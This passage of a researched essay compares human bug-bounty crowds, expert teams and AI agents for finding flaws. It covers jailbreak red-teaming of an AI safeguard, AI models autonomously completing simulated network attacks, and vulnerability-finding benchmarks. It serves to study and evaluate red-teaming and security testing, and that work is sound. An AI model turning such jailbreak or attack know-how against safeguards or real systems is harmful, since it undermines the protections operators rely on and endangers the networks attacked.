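No published study seems to have given a crowd and a small expert team the same AI safeguard, the same rules and the same time. The organizer of such a study would need to freeze the system and keep each group's findings from the other, as with the comparison between hunters and in-house software testers. Equal budgets would further complicate the comparison, because the same money buys very different amounts of each group's time.

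Anthropic's prizes in the public challenge came to about $15 per hour of red-teaming, and its payments in the invited bounty came to about $20. If experts charged $150 an hour, the $55,000 that bought 3,700 hours from the crowd would buy 367 hours from experts, or about 73 hours from each of five people. The experts would have to be ten times as productive per hour to match the crowd, but each could work longer than the fastest successful entrant in the public challenge did.

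The budget should cover all the organizer's costs, including recruitment, platform fees, computing and grading. A crowd that sends hundreds of reports could spend much of its budget on grading. The organizer should also give both groups the same questions, information about the system, automated tools and number of attempts at the grader. If only the experts could see an unguarded model, the experiment would partly measure the value of that access.

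Both groups would need the same definition of success, and specialists should judge the answers without knowing who obtained them. The organizer should record the time to the first universal jailbreak separately from the number of distinct kinds of failure, and decide beforehand what makes two kinds distinct. Prizes should reward both the first universal jailbreak and the discovery of different kinds of failure. If only the first success earns a prize, people have little reason to continue after somebody wins, and the count of distinct kinds will be too low.

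One trial wouldn't be enough. Even if the chances from the start of this section were exactly right, at 95% for 300 ordinary participants and 41% for five experts, both groups would succeed or both would fail in 42% of trials. The organizer would need to repeat the trial on perhaps a dozen different safeguards, with new participants each time so that nobody could reuse what they had learned earlier.

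## Do many AI agents make a varied crowd?

An organization that wants AI agents to search for its bugs can run one model many times, run several different models, or invite people who bring their own AI tools. Running the same model again gives it another chance to find bugs it missed. A different model may also find bugs that the first one never would, and a person may have information that no model was given, such as how the web shop's refunds are supposed to work.

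### What five runs can do

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models on multi-step attacks. AISI estimated that people would need 20 hours to complete this one, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. At that 30% success rate, five independent runs would have an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>).

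Ten attempts are too few to estimate the 30% rate precisely. The true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, which would put the chance of at least one success in five runs between 29% and over 99%. The simulated network also had no active defenders or security monitoring, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The rate would probably be lower on a well-defended network.

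The calculation doesn't cover flaws the model never finds. The simulated attack has one goal, which the model has shown it can reach. A bug search has many goals, so an average success rate of 30% could mean that the model has a 30% chance of finding each bug, or that it often finds half of them and never finds the rest.

Suppose the web shop has 100 bugs and one run of any model finds 30 of them on average. A "limited" model has a 60% chance of finding each of 50 bugs and no chance of finding the other 50. The expected-findings formula gives these totals:

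| Search | Different bugs found |
|---|---|
| 10 runs of a model with a 30% chance of finding every bug | 97 |
| 10 runs of one limited model | 50 |
| 5 runs each of two limited models that can both find 30 of the same bugs | 70 |
| 10 people who each run the same limited model once and have a 2% chance of finding each remaining bug themselves | 59 |
| 100 such people | 93 |

The 100 people would send about 3,100 reports, of which 97% would be duplicates. But they would also find 43 bugs that the model couldn't find in any number of runs. So people who share a tool can add to what it finds, even when most of their reports are duplicates.

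A newer version of a model may also complete tasks that no run of the previous version could. In May, the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

### Repeating the same search

Snyk, which sells a code scanner, tested repetition by running five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript projects (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026, *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*). The answer key was a list of 44 flaws from Snyk's own scanner, so the results measure agreement with the company's product.

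Claude Opus 4.6, on its medium setting, found the same 25 of the 44 listed flaws in all five runs, so the last four runs added none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 36 at least once, including 29 in every run. Sonnet therefore found at least 11 listed flaws that Opus missed in all five runs.

But the five configurations also tended to miss the same kinds of flaws. Each found only about half of the path traversal flaws, which let a user reach files outside the intended folder, and four never found the improper sanitization flaws. All five used Anthropic models and the same prompt, so a wider mix of models and prompts might have had less overlap in what it missed.

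The reports outside the answer key varied much more. Of the 161 reports, counting each configuration separately, 80 appeared in only one of five runs. Many could be false, so this variety may not be useful. Agreement between runs doesn't show that a report is true either. In one project, all 25 runs reported a database flaw in code that never used a database. In another, all 25 reported a flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed and that Tal and colleagues think is probably real.

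### Mixing different models

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) is the largest comparison of models on real code. The researchers ran 24 combinations of model and agent software twice each on an application whose flaws were not public, so the models could not have memorized reports of them. They confirmed 265 flaws after review. The best combination found 60.4% of these in its two runs, and 14.3% were found by only one model.

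The researchers conclude that the models complement each other. However, they compare two runs of the best combination with 48 runs in total, and 48 runs of one model would also find more flaws than two runs would. By their figures, a second run of the same combination raised the number of flaws found by 9% to 48%.

The overlap method can roughly estimate how many flaws repeated runs of the same combination could find. The best combination found about 160 in its two runs. Even if those runs had overlapped as little as any in the study, the estimate would be only about 208, well short of 265. This suggests that other models found flaws the best one couldn't, but it isn't proof, because the method tends to underestimate totals. A firmer test would check whether two different models overlap less than two runs of the same model do.

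Different models can still miss the same flaws if they use the same tool. All 24 combinations used DeepSec, an open-source scanner that first selects suspicious files with simple text patterns and heuristics. It selected about 150 files for the models to investigate. All 24 combinations could easily have missed a flaw that involved only other files, and that flaw would then be missing from the 265 as well.

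Studies of repairing known flaws, a different task from finding them, disagree about the value of mixing models. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), 98 flaws were repaired by at least one of 13 models and agents, but only five of these were repaired by all 13, and 15 by just one. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested 14 models on 56 flaws and found only two that just one model could repair. It concludes that combining those models would bring little benefit. The studies used different models and flaws, so the value of a mix probably depends on both.

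### Do models make the same mistakes?

Research outside security also suggests that AI agents may share blind spots. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

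When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also did so more often, even when they came from different companies. If the same is true of bug hunting, the best models together may find fewer bugs than their separate scores suggest. But this measure doesn't show how often one model succeeded where the other failed, which matters more in a search for bugs.

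*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.77, averaging three models reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters. For three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent is about 2.1.

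The difference is large, but part of the correlation may come from the questions, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human range also comes from a different study. Averaging forecasts works only if everyone is roughly right, whereas one success is enough in a bug search. The results from the 24 combinations are more relevant to bug hunting and show considerable differences between models.

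### AI agents in security contests

In a capture-the-flag contest, teams solve security puzzles and submit a hidden text, or "flag", to prove each solution. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports how an agent called CAI performed in five of these contests. These results also come from the company that developed the agent.

| Contest | Teams | CAI's highest rank | CAI's final rank |
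|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans | 163 | 6 | 21 |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 | 22 | 859 |
| Dragos OT | Over 1,200 | 1 | 6 |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 | 14 | 21 |
| Neurogrid | 155, all AI | 1 | 1 |

CAI finished first overall only at Neurogrid, where it had no human opponents and captured 41 of 45 flags, although its developers claim first place at several events in their summary. They also call this kind of contest a solved game for well-engineered agents. CAI's final ranks understate its ability in some contests because the developers paused it early or entered it late. At Cyber Apocalypse, it ran for three of the 72 hours.

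In the Dragos contest, more hours might not have helped CAI. It stopped scoring after about 20 hours, with 18,900 points, and its developers paused it at hour 24. Three human teams finished with 19,900. CAI had been unable to solve a task worth 1,000 points, exactly the difference in scores, so those teams had probably solved it.

In AI vs Humans, several AI teams finished with about the same score as CAI, which solved 19 of the 20 tasks. The developers suggest that agents had reached a performance ceiling. If the teams all failed the same task, entering more of them would have led to faster solutions but not to more tasks being solved.

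Contest tasks normally have a known solution, so they are a poor test of whether agents can find flaws nobody expects. The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, gives better evidence. Galea Curmi and Wilde report that, under independent scoring, its autonomous systems found most of the flaws the organizers had planted and 18 real ones in open-source software.

### Duplicates on the Linux kernel security list

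People who use AI tools also find many of the same bugs, though they might be expected to bring more variety than the tools alone. The clearest evidence comes from the Linux kernel's security list. Kernel developer Willy Tarreau, quoted by Willison (2026) in April, said the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and now received between five and ten a day. He said most were correct, but duplicates now arrived daily, which had never happened before, from people using "(possibly slightly) different tools".

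In *Documentation*, a May message to other kernel developers, Tarreau (2026) estimated that there was about one duplicate report a day, with some bugs reported three times. He had also asked a model on his own computer to look for one class of bug in the kernel's networking code, and it found a bug that somebody else had recently published, without being given a hint.

The same month, Linus Torvalds complained of "different people finding the same things with the same tools", in a message that LWN's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4* reproduces. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells people to treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day.

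These statements show that shared tools can lead people to the same bugs, but the increase in reports would have produced more duplicates anyway. The list receives roughly 20 times as many reports as it did two years earlier, so there are about 400 times as many pairs of reports that could be duplicates. If flaws were as plentiful as before and took as long to fix, one accidental duplicate a year would become more than one a day.

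The duplicate rate isn't unusually high either. If the list still received five to ten reports a day in May, one duplicate a day means that about 11–25% of the flaws had more than one reporter. Herr and colleagues found rates of 11% for Chrome and 22% for Android years before these tools existed.

The same-day reports are harder to explain by volume alone. But people can also converge on similar bugs without AI. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* describes a researcher who published a kernel flaw closely related to one that another researcher had reported privately. The researcher who published the flaw had noticed it in a public code change and said that no AI was involved.

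AI tools have also helped people find many new bugs in the kernel. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of cataloged vulnerabilities fixed in each release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000. Slashdot's *AI Reviews Bring 'New Normal' to Linux Release Candidates* reports that in August Torvalds described many small fixes across drivers, file systems and networking code, many of them due to AI review. So the tools help find bugs in many parts of the kernel, even though their users often duplicate each other's work. But this doesn't show that the tools find many kinds of flaw.

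### HackerOne's case for human variety

Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, argued in November 2026 that more models don't necessarily bring the variety that more people do, especially if the models have similar training data and examine the same targets. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne’s CEO*, she said people are still better at finding business logic flaws, which depend on how an organization is supposed to work. The order for minus one pair of shoes is an example. HackerOne sells access to a crowd of people, so it benefits if customers believe her.

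Sprague cited a HackerOne survey in which 85% of hunters said they were building their AI skills and 68% said AI had pushed them toward more complex bugs with higher bounties. Business logic was named as the fastest-growing category by 72%. These answers fit the idea that hunters specialize where they face less competition from machines, but they could also mean that AI tools are helping hunters find more logic flaws. The survey doesn't measure what models miss, and Sprague called the evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive".

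An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, written from inside HackerOne, goes further and claims that a hundred runs of one model produce only "variations of one kind". Opus 4.6's identical lists in the Snyk test support this, but some combinations in the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde found many new flaws on a second run. The article also notes that HackerOne's payments to hunters rose by more than 25% in a year. The rise shows demand for hunters' reports, but because hunters now produce many of these with AI, it doesn't show demand for flaws that only people can find.

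The kernel reports support Sprague's warning about similar models, but they also weaken her case for the crowd. The people who sent duplicates presumably had different backgrounds, yet they found the same bugs. A crowd's reports stay varied only if its members do more than pass on what a shared tool finds.

### What agents can do that hunters can't

An organization can direct its agents in ways it can't direct a crowd. Agents keep searching as long as someone pays for them, however many rivals they have. They can also read each other's findings and search elsewhere, while the first-reporter rule gives hunters a reason to keep their own findings secret.

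*Arbiter* (2026) used a similar method to search for conflicting instructions in the prompts that govern AI coding agents. It gave each model the earlier models' findings and an instruction to look where they had not. The models reported different kinds of problem, which the paper presents as evidence that they complement each other. But the instruction alone could have produced much of that difference, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would differ without it. This hardly matters to an organization that only wants wider coverage. It would still need to check the category labels, because the models sorted 116 findings about one agent into 107 categories, many of which probably overlap.

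Different tools can also change what a model finds. Galea Curmi and Wilde describe how Google gave a model a debugger and a code browser, which it used to find a flaw in the SQLite database that extensive fuzzing had missed. In their own experiment, they replaced a minimal prompt with detailed instructions and a map of how the program's functions connect. Findings, weighted by severity, rose by 86% for a small model, 36% and 20% for two others, and only 2% for GPT-5.5. The weaker models benefited more, but these totals don't show whether the extra information led them to flaws that GPT-5.5 had missed.

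Cost is the simplest argument for agents. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on the same university network of about 8,000 devices. Some versions of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent, cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The agents were good at working through a large network systematically and in parallel, but they made more false reports than the professionals and struggled with graphical interfaces.

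At those prices, an organization could buy more than three hours of agent time for the price of one hour of a professional's. That is a good use of money while the agents keep finding new flaws, although staff must spend time checking the extra false reports. If a flaw is visible only through a graphical interface that the agents can't operate, three hours of agent time may be worth less than one hour of a professional's.
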